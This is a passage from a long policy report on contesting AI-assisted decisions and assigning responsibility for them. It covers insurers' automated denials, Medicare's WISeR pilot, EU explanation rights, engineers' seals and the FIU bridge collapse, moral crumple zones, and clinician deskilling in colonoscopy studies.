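| Right denials that patients appeal | 24 (3%) | 24 (12%) |
| Appeals that succeed | 96 of 120 (80%) | 96 of 120 (80%) |

Insurer A's patients appeal mostly when they have a good case, and insurer B's appeal more or less at random. In reality, the sickest patients may have the strongest cases and be the least able to appeal. A successful appeal also does not always reveal a mistake. The doctor may have sent a test result missing from the first request, or the insurer may have given in because a dispute would cost more than the treatment.

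Finding the error rate requires reviewing a random sample of all denials, including the ones nobody appealed. The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services published such a review in 2022, covering 250 prior authorisation denials that 15 large Medicare Advantage insurers issued in one week of June 2019. In 13% of them, the request had met Medicare's coverage rules. That is far below 80%, but at that rate 3.2 million denials would include about 416,000 wrong ones.

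The sample provides no evidence about nH Predict, which UnitedHealth says it began to use in July 2019. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that federal investigators looked at appeals over nursing-home stays and found that insurers had reversed 97% of the appealed denials that naviHealth had processed. A rate that high is a strong reason to audit the denials that nobody appealed.

### Medicare's WISeR model

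Traditional Medicare rarely required prior authorisation until January 2026, when it began a six-year trial in six states. The trial, called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model (WISeR), covers services that officials consider prone to waste or fraud, such as steroid injections for back pain. Six private companies use AI to check requests against Medicare's existing rules. Only a licensed clinician may recommend that Medicare not pay, according to *US Medicare is testing AI to review care* (Financial Express).

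A refusal under WISeR is not a payment decision, so the patient cannot formally appeal it. Her doctor can send the request again, ask to speak to a reviewer, or provide the treatment and appeal after Medicare refuses to pay. A patient who can't risk having to pay for the treatment has only the first two options.

Requests and conversations with reviewers can both be slow. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare* reports that some Arizona doctors spent over an hour on the phone trying to arrange a conversation with a reviewer, then waited weeks for it. An executive at an Ohio urology practice estimated that requests took two weeks, although the programme aims for 72 hours. In Texas, about 62% of requests succeeded at the first attempt. Fu's *Medicare AI program made them suffer in pain. Now they want answers* reports similar complaints from doctors in Washington State. Even patients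 who get their treatment may lose time to the process. Bill Curry, an Oklahoma cattle farmer, told CBS News that one injection had taken two trips and ten hours on the road (*Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays*).

The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, says the programme aims to reduce inappropriate care without delaying appropriate care. CMS pays the companies a share of the savings from denied claims and penalises them for inappropriate decisions or high appeal rates, according to HPPR's *As AI becomes part of traditional Medicare reviews, Oklahomans worry* (2026). A company can lower its appeal rate by refusing fewer appropriate requests, but also by making refusals harder to dispute. CMS could avoid rewarding companies for obstructing appeals by basing the penalty on a random audit of refusals.

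The programme has reduced treatment. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports that, compared with the other states, spinal steroid injections fell by 15.0% and the other targeted services by 19.5% over the first six months. The researchers could not tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. Some doctors may have expected a refusal and never asked for approval, which would leave their patients with no decision to contest.

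Much of what outsiders know about the companies' performance comes from a lawsuit by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. The group obtained about 1,800 pages of records, which no patient disputing a single injection could have expected to get. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports that within three months CMS had asked at least four of the six companies for information or a plan to correct problems. In the summer, Senate Democrats tried to end the programme but lost the vote. CMS plans to add more services and to exempt doctors who comply well with the rules.

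### Laws that require a clinician's own judgement

Some states regulate the first decision as well as the appeal. Arizona's HB 2175, which took effect in July 2026, requires a health plan's medical director to review each case individually and exercise independent judgement before the plan denies a claim or prior authorisation as medically unnecessary. The director may not rely solely on someone else's recommendation. A 2025 Texas law is stricter about software, because it bars the firms that review requests from using an automated system to make such a denial, even in part. California passed its law on first decisions in 2024, after the Cigna reviews became public.

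These laws let a patient challenge a decision on the specific ground that no doctor properly considered her case. This will be hard to prove, because a signature doesn't show what the director read. A regulator could require insurers to log which documents he opened and give the log to any patient who appeals. Arizona's wording also seems to let him rely heavily on a recommendation, as long as he doesn't rely on it alone.

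State laws also do not apply to many patients, because federal law generally overrides them in Medicare Advantage. HB 2175 would therefore probably not help someone in Lokken's position. Since 2024, federal rules have required Medicare Advantage plans to base decisions on the individual patient's circumstances. A physician or other qualified professional must also review any denial made on medical grounds.

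### European rights to an explanation and a challenge

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Article 22 allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them or if the person has explicitly consented. If the decision is based on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. Stricter limits apply to health data.

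Most medical AI falls outside Article 22 because a clinician formally makes the decision. Ankolekar (2026), in *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*, points out that oversight meant to protect patients may therefore weaken their legal claim to an explanation.

The Court of Justice narrowed this gap in December 2023 with its ruling on SCHUFA's credit scores. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a score and that the bank had made the decision, but the court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. Otherwise a rejected applicant would have been stuck, because the bank could not explain the score and SCHUFA claimed it had decided nothing. A patient could try the same argument about a risk score that doctors almost always follow, but the ruling concerned credit, and other courts may not extend it to medicine.

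In February 2025 the court ruled on what an explanation must contain. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but an explanation of how different data would have changed the result might be. In rehabilitation, that explanation could be "if you could walk less than 20 metres, the system would have predicted another week". A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to the authority or court, which weighs the secret against the person's rights.

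Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to a clear explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements, even if the decision is not fully automated. The right covers only systems listed in Annex III, which include some used in health insurance and emergency triage. Many diagnostic tools count as high-risk only because they are medical devices under Annex I, so Article 86 does not cover them. It also gives no right to have the decision changed.

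An explanation that satisfies the law can still be useless to the patient. Ankolekar reports that between 22% and 58% of EU citizens have difficulty with the health information they need. She suggests telling patients what the system recommends, how confident it is, where it is known to perform badly and what the alternatives are, and checking whether they can answer questions about what they were told.

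Article 86 may have little effect before December 2027, because it depends on the high-risk rules that the EU postponed in July 2026. Article 22 may also change, because in November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. People would keep the rights to human intervention and to contest the decision, but more people would have to rely on them.

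### Decisions addressed to no one

Drivers are not notified when a monitoring system classifies a bridge as safe. The result affects thousands of people, but none of them has an individual case to appeal. The AI Act does little to help, because Article 86 excludes systems used in critical infrastructure. Some deployers of other high-risk systems must assess the effects on people's rights beforehand, and DLA Piper notes that this assessment must describe complaint mechanisms. Electricity and water systems are also exempt from that duty.

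The public can still act collectively, starting with published inspection records. The US government publishes condition ratings for more than 600,000 bridges. They included the Fern Hollow Bridge in Pittsburgh, which inspectors had rated poor since 2011. In 2018 a resident sent the city a photograph of a brace that had rusted through. The bridge collapsed in January 2022, and the National Transportation Safety Board blamed the city's failure to act on repeated recommendations from its inspectors. The board also found errors in the calculations behind the bridge's weight limit. AI played no part in this case. Residents had access to the ratings and good reasons to object, but nobody with the power to close the bridge was required to answer them.

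An owner who uses AI to monitor a bridge could publish each serious warning with the engineer's response, and reply in writing to any member of the public who reports damage. A duty to do this might also have helped the citizen who warned about the Hartford roof, because the engineers would have had to explain publicly why it sagged twice as much as predicted.

Engineers can see dangers that the public cannot, but may fear losing their jobs if they speak out. In Britain they can report confidentially to CROSS (Collaborative Reporting for Safer Structures), which removes identifying details and publishes the report with expert comments. If an AI design tool made a certain kind of beam too small, one engineer's report could alert every firm that uses the tool. However, CROSS cannot order a repair, and because the published report is anonymous, people inside an affected building may not realise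 it is about their building.

A public inquiry can have stronger powers. In Britain, a statutory inquiry can compel witnesses to appear and organisations to produce documents, but it usually begins after a disaster and takes years. The inquiry into the Grenfell Tower fire in London, which killed 72 people in June 2017, published its final report in September 2024. Its recommendations can protect people in other buildings.

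Regulators can act before anyone is hurt. Article 85 of the AI Act lets anyone with grounds to believe that someone has broken the Act complain to the national authority that supervises the market. In many American states, a public consumer advocate can represent households when the state regulates electricity companies. An advocate would be well placed to investigate a case like RAND's example of an AI system that diverts energy from older homes, because the pattern appears only when someone compares many households.

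People can't contest a grid decision at the time if it takes effect within seconds, but they can contest the rules in advance, such as the order in which an automatic system cuts off districts in an emergency. A district with many people on home ventilators has a strong case for being cut off last, but its residents can make that case only if the operator publishes the order or a regulator reviews it on their behalf.

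### Who has the time and money to appeal

An appeal takes time, energy and often a doctor willing to write letters. The families named in the UnitedHealth case paid around $220,000 for care themselves, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered. A family without savings could not have paid that while contesting the decision.

Appeals can widen a gap between rich and poor even if the original errors fall equally on both. Suppose an insurer wrongly denies care to 100 wealthy patients and 100 poor ones. If 40 of the wealthy patients and ten of the poor ones appeal, and nine in ten appeals succeed, 64 wealthy patients and 91 poor ones are left without care. Both groups are still better off than they would be with no appeals, so this inequality is a reason to improve the process rather than abolish it.

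Free advisers and rules that let a doctor appeal on the patient's behalf can help, but someone still has to request the appeal. Automatic review removes that step. Medicare Advantage already has a version of it, in which a plan that rejects an appeal on medical grounds must automatically send the case to an independent reviewer. Extending this to every unchallenged denial would be expensive, since reviewing 2.8 million denials at half an hour each would take about 800 full-time reviewers.

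An organisation can use a successful appeal to help other people affected by the same error. DLA Piper argues that repeated successes should lead an organisation to fix the underlying problem as well as the individual cases. If 20 patients win their appeals because a model misread the same kind of test result, the insurer could reopen every denial that relied on such a result. It can find those denials only if it kept each patient's record as it stood when the decision was made.

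Insurers could also keep paying until the appeal is over. They would then pay for some care that patients did not need, and more people would appeal with weak cases. But if wrongly ending a patient's rehabilitation does ten times as much harm as paying for a few unnecessary days, continuing to pay is worthwhile whenever the appeal has more than about a 9% chance of success. On that assumption, the policy would still do more good than harm if weak appeals brought the success rate down from 80% to 10%.

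## Who has the authority to refuse, and who is blamed

A doctor who reviews appeals for an insurer may have full authority to reverse a denial but still hesitate if managers question every reversal. People who oversee AI systems can be in the same position. An overseer has formal power to refuse if the rules let her say no, and practical freedom if she can reasonably bear the consequences of doing so. She is liable if she has to answer for the result, in court or before the body that licenses her.

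A hospital can leave a doctor liable for an AI system's mistakes without giving her the formal power or the practical freedom to stop them. Suppose the system drafts discharge letters. The doctor on duty must sign each one before the patient leaves, and only the head of department may hold a letter back. She has 60 to sign on a night when she is also treating patients, so she can't read them closely. If a wrong dose in one letter harms a patient, she could still be held liable because she signed it. The executive who chose the system and set the workload could change both, but the patient's lawyers may never learn his name.

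A written policy shows who is formally allowed to refuse an AI recommendation. To find out whether staff can refuse in practice, the hospital could trace the last 20 people who did, and ask how long it took and whether anyone reprimanded them. If nobody has refused in a year, and the system is known to make errors, staff probably aren't free to refuse, despite the policy.

### The engineer's signature and seal

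Structural engineering has long given the same person the power to refuse a design and liability for approving it. In the United States, a state-licensed professional engineer must normally sign and seal the plans for a bridge or large building. She may seal only work that she did herself or that others did in her responsible charge, meaning under her direct control and supervision. She can stop a bad design by withholding the seal. If she seals it and the structure fails, she may lose her licence and have to pay damages.

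The engineer's seal doesn't guarantee the practical freedom to refuse, because an impatient client can look for a more obliging engineer. It also doesn't prevent honest mistakes. Many authorities therefore require engineers who did not work on the design to check unusual structures. In Britain, a separate organisation must check the most complex highway structures.

American engineering bodies want to keep this arrangement when the work involves AI. ASCE's *Policy Statement 573* (2024) holds that civil engineers must remain responsible for their projects and for public safety, since AI "cannot be held accountable". NCSEA, a federation of structural engineers' associations, likewise advises in its webinar answers, updated in July 2025, that engineers must validate every output and that a design error to which AI contributed is comparable to a mistake by an intern or junior engineer.

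Comparing an AI tool to an intern is more useful for deciding who is liable than for deciding how to check the work. An engineer can ask an intern why he chose a beam and learn over several months which tasks he does badly. An AI tool may give a fluent explanation that has little to do with how it produced the answer, and it may give many firms the same error in the same week.

The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) wants anyone who designs, develops, deploys or oversees AI that directly affects public safety to meet the standards of engineering licensure. A programmer who trains a model to size beams would then have a professional duty of her own. The society's members might gain work from such a rule, and the rule would be hard to apply to a general language model whose developers don't know that someone will use it on a bridge.

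In Britain, the Institution of Structural Engineers' *Implementing AI in structural engineering* suggests that a senior engineer review any design an AI tool produces. It also advises firms to give staff a way to report safety concerns, possibly anonymously, and to have a means of shutting down an unsafe tool and tracing earlier projects that may contain the same error. A junior engineer could then raise a concern without openly accusing the person whose name is on the drawings.

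*Leading Through AI Risk* (ACEC Research Institute, 2026), published by the research arm of an association of American engineering firms, draws on 21 interviews with engineering firms, clients, insurers, lawyers, licensing authorities, consultants and technology suppliers. Participants agreed that the firm and its licensed engineers stay responsible. The lawyers and insurers said that liability arises when engineers rely on an AI output without reasonable review. A couple of participants expected that firms might also have to explain in future lawsuits why they had not used AI to check their work, so an engineer could be blamed for using AI badly or for not using it. The interviews cannot show how common these views are among engineers.

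### Signing a design that nobody can recompute

For decades, engineers have signed designs they could not recompute by hand, because structural software solves thousands of equations at once. According to the ACEC Research Institute, people concerned with licensing expect the signer to know enough to evaluate AI-assisted work independently. This is less demanding than recomputing the work.

An engineer can check the sizes an AI tool proposes for 3,000 beams and columns without knowing how it found them. She can enter the sizes in conventional software, apply the loads and see whether each member is strong enough. She can then check the most critical members by hand, which is the kind of check that could have exposed the error at Sleipner A. But she has to work out the loads herself, because if she takes them from the AI tool, she may miss any load it left out, such as snow drifting against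 a parapet.

Other outputs are much harder to check. A monitoring system might predict from vibration patterns that a bridge has 20 years of life left, without using an established formula. An engineer could not honestly certify that number, but she could sign a decision to inspect the bridge every six months if the inspection records justify that interval whether or not the prediction is right. If she cannot find grounds that are independent of the prediction, she should refuse to sign. The Institution of Structural Engineers points out that many jurisdictions require "competent persons" to carry out design, and a firm whose engineers cannot evaluate a tool's designs may not meet that requirement.

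### The Florida International University bridge

In March 2018 a pedestrian bridge under construction at Florida International University (FIU) in Miami collapsed onto a busy road, even though licensed engineers had signed the design calculations and another firm had reviewed the design. The case did not involve AI. *Pedestrian Bridge Collapse Over SW 8th Street* (2019) is the official report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

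The main span was a concrete truss, a frame of diagonal and vertical members between the deck and a canopy. At the north end, a diagonal pushed outwards against the deck, and the joint between them had to stop the diagonal from sliding off the end. The designers, from the firm FIGG, underestimated the force on this joint by nearly half and overestimated the joint's strength.

Another firm, Louis Berger, did the independent review, but did not check the joints where the truss met the deck and canopy, or the stages of construction. Its reviewer recognised that he should have, but said he had too little time and money. The NTSB found that the firm was not qualified for the work. The force on the joint depends largely on the weight of the span and the slope of the diagonal, so a qualified reviewer who checked the joint could have estimated the force by hand.

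Cracks appeared as soon as the span had to carry its own weight, and they grew for 19 days. On 10 March, crews placed the span over the eight-lane road and released the steel rods that had been squeezing the diagonal, and the cracks then got worse.

| Organisation | Role | What it did about the cracks |
|---|---|---|
| MCM | Builder | Told FIGG on 12 March that some cracks were large and of concern, then passed on FIGG's reassurance |
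| FIGG | Designer | Said repeatedly that the cracks were not a safety issue, and recommended tightening the rods again |
| Bolton, Perez | Inspector | Recommended monitoring the cracks, and on 15 March asked for a written plan for the rods but got only a verbal answer |
| Structural Technologies | Contractor for the rods | Said FIGG's engineer needed to analyse the bridge before any more work, and was told it had misunderstood |
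| FIU and the Florida Department of Transportation | Owner and state road authority | Attended a meeting on 15 March at which FIGG said there was no safety concern |

FIGG's lead engineer had looked at the cracks shortly before that meeting. According to the inspector's minutes, he said they looked more significant in person than in photographs. He had not sought an independent review of the repair because he saw it as returning the bridge to an earlier condition rather than changing the design. At 1:46 p.m., while a crew was working on the rods, the span fell on cars waiting at a red light, killing one worker and five people in the cars.

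The designers disputed the official cause and pointed to a concrete surface that the builder had not roughened, according to Equipment World's *NTSB* (2019). The NTSB concluded that the joint would have been too weak even with a roughened surface.

FIGG's engineer had the formal power and practical freedom to refuse, and he was liable, but he still made the wrong judgement. Everyone else could treat his assurance as a reason to carry on. The NTSB criticised FIGG, the builder, the inspector, the university and the state for failing to stop work and close the road. *Street Should Have Closed before FIU Bridge Collapse, Feds Say* (WLRN, 2019) reports that federal work-safety investigators also concluded that the engineers in charge should have closed the road.

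Justifying a road closure did not require proving the designer wrong. The road carried about 60,000 vehicles a day. If a one-day closure had delayed each by 15 minutes, and an hour of delay costs $20, the closure would have cost $300,000. If a collapse would kill five people, and preventing each death is worth $10 million, closing the road was worthwhile as long as the chance of collapse that day was above 0.6%. An inspector looking at growing cracks 8 to 10 centimetres deep could reasonably believe the chance was that high without knowing more about trusses than the designer.

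A bridge owner could let any inspector close the road at once, but require both the designer and an independent engineer to agree before it reopens. The same rule would be useful if an AI monitoring system indicated that the bridge was safe. In ASCE's *Florida International University Pedestrian Bridge Collapse*, a committee that studied the official report stresses the importance of defining complex roles and responsibilities.

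### The moral crumple zone

Investigators blamed FIGG's engineers for a design that the engineers controlled. In other accidents, the blame falls on a human operator who had limited control over the automated system that failed. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) names such operators after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator absorbs the moral and legal blame, which protects the system and, by implication, the people who designed and managed it.

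One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, which involved automation but not AI. A valve stuck open and let cooling water drain away. The operators had no direct reading of how much water remained, so they inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, and a presidential commission wrote that without human failures the accident would have been a minor incident. But managers had ignored recurring trouble with the pipe that set off the accident, and had told workers to take shortcuts when testing valves.

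Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse. She objects to accounts that concentrate on their mistakes and neglect the people who designed the control room, ran the plant and regulated it.

She also discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while driving itself. Uber had put a safety driver at the wheel to take over in an emergency. Investigators found that the driver had been looking at her phone, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors had declined to charge Uber, although the company had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving. The driver neglected her job, so some of the blame was fair, but Uber had chosen to rely on one person to stay attentive through long stretches when nothing happened.

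Elish's argument rests on a few famous accidents, so it can't show how often operators take more than their share of the blame. The term "moral crumple zone" is also easy to overuse. FIGG's engineer was heavily blamed, but he was responsible for the design, gave the reassurances and planned the repair. Whether someone is a moral crumple zone depends on what they could have done with the time and information available.

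### What it costs a doctor to disagree

Even a doctor with time and information may find it safer to agree with an AI system. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026), an article in The BMJ, describes a specialist who examines a patient's thyroid by ultrasound and judges a lump to be a harmless cyst. An AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer. If she accepts the output, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If she overrides it, she has to document her decision, reassure the patient and justify not doing the biopsy. If she overrides it and the AI turns out to be right, treatment is delayed and she may be liable.

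The decision that best protects the doctor may therefore differ from the one that is best for the patient. Suppose a missed cancer is 20 times as bad for the patient as an unnecessary biopsy. A biopsy is then worthwhile if the chance of cancer is above 1 in 21, or about 5%. An unnecessary biopsy does the doctor almost no harm, but she could be sued for missing a cancer that the AI had flagged. If missing it is 100 times as bad for her as ordering an unnecessary biopsy, she protects herself by ordering a biopsy whenever the chance of cancer is above about 1%. She would then order one for a patient with a 3% chance of cancer, who would be better off without it.

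Toro-Tobon and his colleagues argue that putting a "clinician in the loop" shifts responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors, who already work at the limits of their time and attention. *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2026), a law article, observes that a lot of governance falls to the individual clinician, although national bodies and hospitals can do some of it.

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt a revised Product Liability Directive, which makes it easier for injured people to sue producers. Bauer notes that it includes duties to disclose evidence, and a presumption in the claimant's favour when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The European Commission dropped a separate AI Liability Directive in 2025. A patient who can sue the developer more easily may still sue the doctor as well, so the doctor still has the same reason to order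 the biopsy. A hospital could weaken that reason by promising to defend any doctor who records why she overrode the AI and gets a colleague's opinion.

### The case for one responsible person

Many professional organisations still want a named person to answer for each decision. Medical Brief reports that Medical Protection, which supports doctors facing legal claims, has a framework in which a clinician supervises, validates and signs off AI outputs.

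There are good reasons to hold the doctor responsible. An AI system cannot pay damages or lose a licence. If a developer, a hospital and a doctor share responsibility without a clear division, each can blame the others, and the patient has to work out whom to sue. A doctor whose name will be on the decision also has a reason to check it. In Miami, five organisations failed to stop the work or close the road, so spreading authority is not enough to make someone use it.

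But these reasons only justify holding a person responsible for what she controls. A doctor can fairly be held responsible for ignoring a blood result on her screen, but not for an alert threshold that a committee chose or a workload that left her 15 seconds per case. A hospital could still have her answer the patient's questions while agreeing to pay the legal costs of errors caused by software, staffing or training. Its contract with the developer could make the developer repay the costs of software faults. The patient would have one person to ask, and the costs would fall on the organisations best placed to prevent similar errors.

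### Whom the public blames

In two experiments published in 2026, Jungmin Choi, Yeun Joon Kim and colleagues examined how people react when hospital care injures a patient. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Healthcare's AI problem isn't technology, it's trust* reports the results.

| Experiment | What the researchers compared | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| First | Harm attributed to AI, to a doctor or to both | People held the hospital more responsible, and were more likely to take legal action, when AI was involved than when only a doctor was |
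| Second | AI working with limited oversight, a doctor reviewing or building on the AI's output, or a doctor combining the AI's input with an independent assessment | People blamed the hospital less, and were less likely to complain, when the doctor made an independent assessment |

Much human oversight of medical AI resembles the arrangement in which a doctor reviews the AI's output. The second experiment suggests that people would blame hospitals less if doctors also assessed the patient themselves. However, the participants were predicting their own behaviour, and injured patients may act differently. A fall in blame for the hospital could also mean that people blamed the doctor more.

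The researchers suggest that hospitals may benefit from presenting AI as part of a collaborative process. This is good advice if the collaboration is real. If a hospital advertises a doctor's involvement but gives her no time to assess the patient, it may protect its own reputation by making her a moral crumple zone, someone who takes the blame for failures she had little power to prevent.

### A model of penalties and oversight

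Liability might improve oversight by showing clients which firms have people capable of correcting their AI, something clients cannot easily see for themselves. Bauer models a contract clause that makes the firm pay if its AI-assisted work fails. A firm with capable overseers expects fewer failures, so it can afford to promise a larger payment than a firm that only claims to have them.

The payment has to be larger than the client's loss, because the client will not always be able to prove the failure. Let *q* be the basic chance of proving it, and *s* the share of that chance lost because the system that produced the work and the system that checks it rely on the same AI model. To compensate the client on average, the payment must be at least

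1 / (*q* × (1 − *s*))

times the loss. If *q* is 85% and *s* is 20%, that is 1 / 0.68, or about 1.47 times the loss.

A court may refuse to enforce such a payment. Since 2015, English courts have treated a clause as an unlawful penalty if it is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest of the party it protects. Bauer assumes that a court would accept capable human oversight as such an interest, but only if firms and clients expect courts to enforce a payment large enough for the clause to work. On this assumption, courts enforce the clauses only if they work, which itself requires people to expect enforcement.

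In the model's English version, a court awards four times the loss if it accepts the interest, and otherwise just the loss. If firms and clients expect an average award of twice the loss, the clause works in about 46% of the model's cases, so the average award becomes 0.46 × 4 + 0.54 × 1, or 2.38 times the loss. Expectations then keep rising until they reach four times the loss. If people start by expecting 1.5 times the loss, the clause works in few cases and expectations fall to just the loss. The starting expectation that separates these two outcomes is 1.77 times the loss.

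A temporary loss of insurance can have a permanent effect in this model. If firms can cover only 1.5 times the loss for three periods, expectations fall below the dividing line and do not recover when insurance returns, although they do recover if the shortage lasts one period.

Bauer knows of no court that has accepted this interest. He set the model's values from legal sources and his earlier work instead of estimating them from data. Software has verified part of the mathematics, but this doesn't show that courts and firms behave as he assumes. The model concerns payments under contracts, so it is a poor guide to the effect of regulators' fines or malpractice claims. It also does not apply where a deterministic calculation can verify the work, as with many beam sizes.

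Clients may be able to avoid the penalty rule by making it one of the firm's main contractual duties to maintain oversight. For example, a client could pay for quarterly drills in which the firm's engineers have to find planted errors.

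## Keeping the skills that oversight depends on

A client can require an engineering firm to employ people who can correct its AI, but those people may lose the ability if AI does the work they used to practise on. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described this problem in industrial plants that used ordinary automation rather than AI. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to specify, which are mostly routine.
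2. Operators have to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.
3. Taking over requires skill and knowledge, which people keep only by using them and seeing the results.
4. Operators used to get this practice from the routine tasks.
5. They therefore become less skilled, yet a takeover demands more skill than usual because something has already gone wrong.

An experienced operator can bring a process to a new temperature smoothly with a few adjustments, while a beginner tends to overshoot and then overcorrect. After years of only watching, the experienced operator may overshoot too. She may not know whether a strange reading comes from a fault or from her own last adjustment.

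An operator who takes over also needs to know what the plant has been doing. Bainbridge notes that operators who ran plants by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking control, to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to take over suddenly doesn't have that time.

Bainbridge concludes that the most reliable automatic systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely intervene. How much training operators need depends on how quickly a skill fades and whether they will need it when they take over, which both vary between jobs. Operators who deal with faults every day already get plenty of practice.

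### Faded skills, missing skills and changed attention

A doctor who reads heart traces well may get worse at it after years of having an AI system read them for her, and a younger doctor who has always had the system may never learn how. Bainbridge reports a similar worry about automated plants, where the first operators had learned by running plants manually but later operators would not have that experience.

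A doctor's attention can also change while her skill stays intact, for instance if she waits for the software to mark something instead of searching the whole image herself. She may search properly again once the software is gone. Practice may restore a faded skill, but a newcomer needs teaching. Telling people to concentrate has limits. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happened.

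### Colonoscopy without AI in Poland

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspected growths on the screen during the examination. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied whether doctors who regularly use this help find fewer adenomas without it.

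Four Polish clinics introduced the AI in late 2021, after which it switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before and after its introduction, leaving out each clinic's first 100 examinations after the change. The 19 doctors were very experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

| | Before AI arrived | Afterwards, on days without AI | Afterwards, on days with AI |
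|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Share that found an adenoma or cancer | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

Without AI, the detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about 60 fewer patients with a detected growth in every 1,000. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but the number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed.

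The study cannot establish that AI caused the fall, because it had no comparison clinics without AI. Poland also suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which gave the clinics room for more patients from their waiting lists. Total examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have hurried. The study had no data on how long each doctor spent inspecting the bowel.

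The last column of the table is another reason for caution. Doctors with AI found growths in a smaller share of patients than they had unaided a few months earlier, although this difference could be chance. A change in patients, a faster pace, or a loss of skill that the AI only partly made up for would each lower detection both with and without AI. A better study would randomly choose which clinics get the AI, then compare unaided detection at all of them over the same months.

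If AI did cause the fall, a change in the doctors' attention seems a more likely explanation than a loss of skill. The doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience and still did 47% of their examinations without AI. Budzyń and colleagues also cite an experiment that found reduced eye movements during colonoscopy with AI.

### Later studies of colonoscopy

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows the share of examinations that found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

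| | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the less experienced doctors improved by a statistically significant amount while using AI. The trial found no loss of skill after the doctors stopped using AI, but it could have missed one. For experienced doctors, the results are compatible with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. Some of the less experienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase, and they also had many more months to learn, which could hide a loss.

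Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, lasting only while doctors use AI in their other examinations. But in a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, doctors also did examinations both with and without AI, and their unaided detection did not fall. According to *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), which answers criticism of that study, this arrangement makes it hard to separate the direct effect of AI from skills that doctors may have gained by using it.

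*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and doctors' reasoning, classes the Polish finding as a "signal", a grade for claims that rest on a single study or on a design open to other explanations. That grade seems right. The finding is a good reason for clinics to measure how well their doctors perform without AI, but a poor basis for predicting how much skill those doctors will lose.

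### What pilots do to stay in practice

Aviation has dealt with this problem for decades, mostly with ordinary automation. Ong, Merle and colleagues (2026), in *Flight rules for clinical AI*, a paper by clinicians and aviation specialists, describe several habits that help pilots keep their skills:

- On routine flights, they sometimes fly by hand when the workload is low or the weather is good.
- EU rules require them to spend 48 hours in high-fidelity simulators every three years.
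- At regular intervals, they record figures such as altitude and remaining fuel and compare them with the flight plan.
- If they no longer understand what the automation is doing, they reduce it step by step or switch it off until they do.

Bainbridge warns that operators can write numbers in a log without noticing what they are. A pilot who has to compare her fuel with the flight plan and explain any shortfall is more likely to notice what she is recording.

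These measures have not eliminated the problem. In 2013, the pilots of Asiana Airlines Flight 214 set the automatic throttle wrongly on the approach to San Francisco. They relied on it to control their speed and did not realise the plane had become too slow to stay in the air. The crash killed passengers and injured many more.

Ong and colleagues recommend that clinicians do a minimum amount of work without AI, and that hospitals measure how well they do it. Britain's eye screening programme for people with diabetes already tests its human graders regularly. In colonoscopy, it would take years to tell whether one doctor's skills had declined. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28% to 22% in the share of examinations that find a growth, a clinic would need about 800 unaided examinations from before the fall and 800 from after it. The Polish doctors averaged about 42 each in the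 three months before AI, so one doctor would need almost five years for each set of 800. A clinic could get an answer sooner by pooling its doctors' results or testing them on recorded examinations with known growths.

Switching off confusing automation is harder to copy in medicine. An automatic landing system has stated limits, such as a maximum crosswind, so pilots know when they must not use it. Language models can give a confident wrong answer without any such warning. Patients also vary far more than aircraft do, and healthcare often lacks aviation's strong central bodies to enforce training rules. Ong and colleagues make plausible proposals but offer no new evidence that these proposals work for doctors.

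### Engineering judgement and separate tasks

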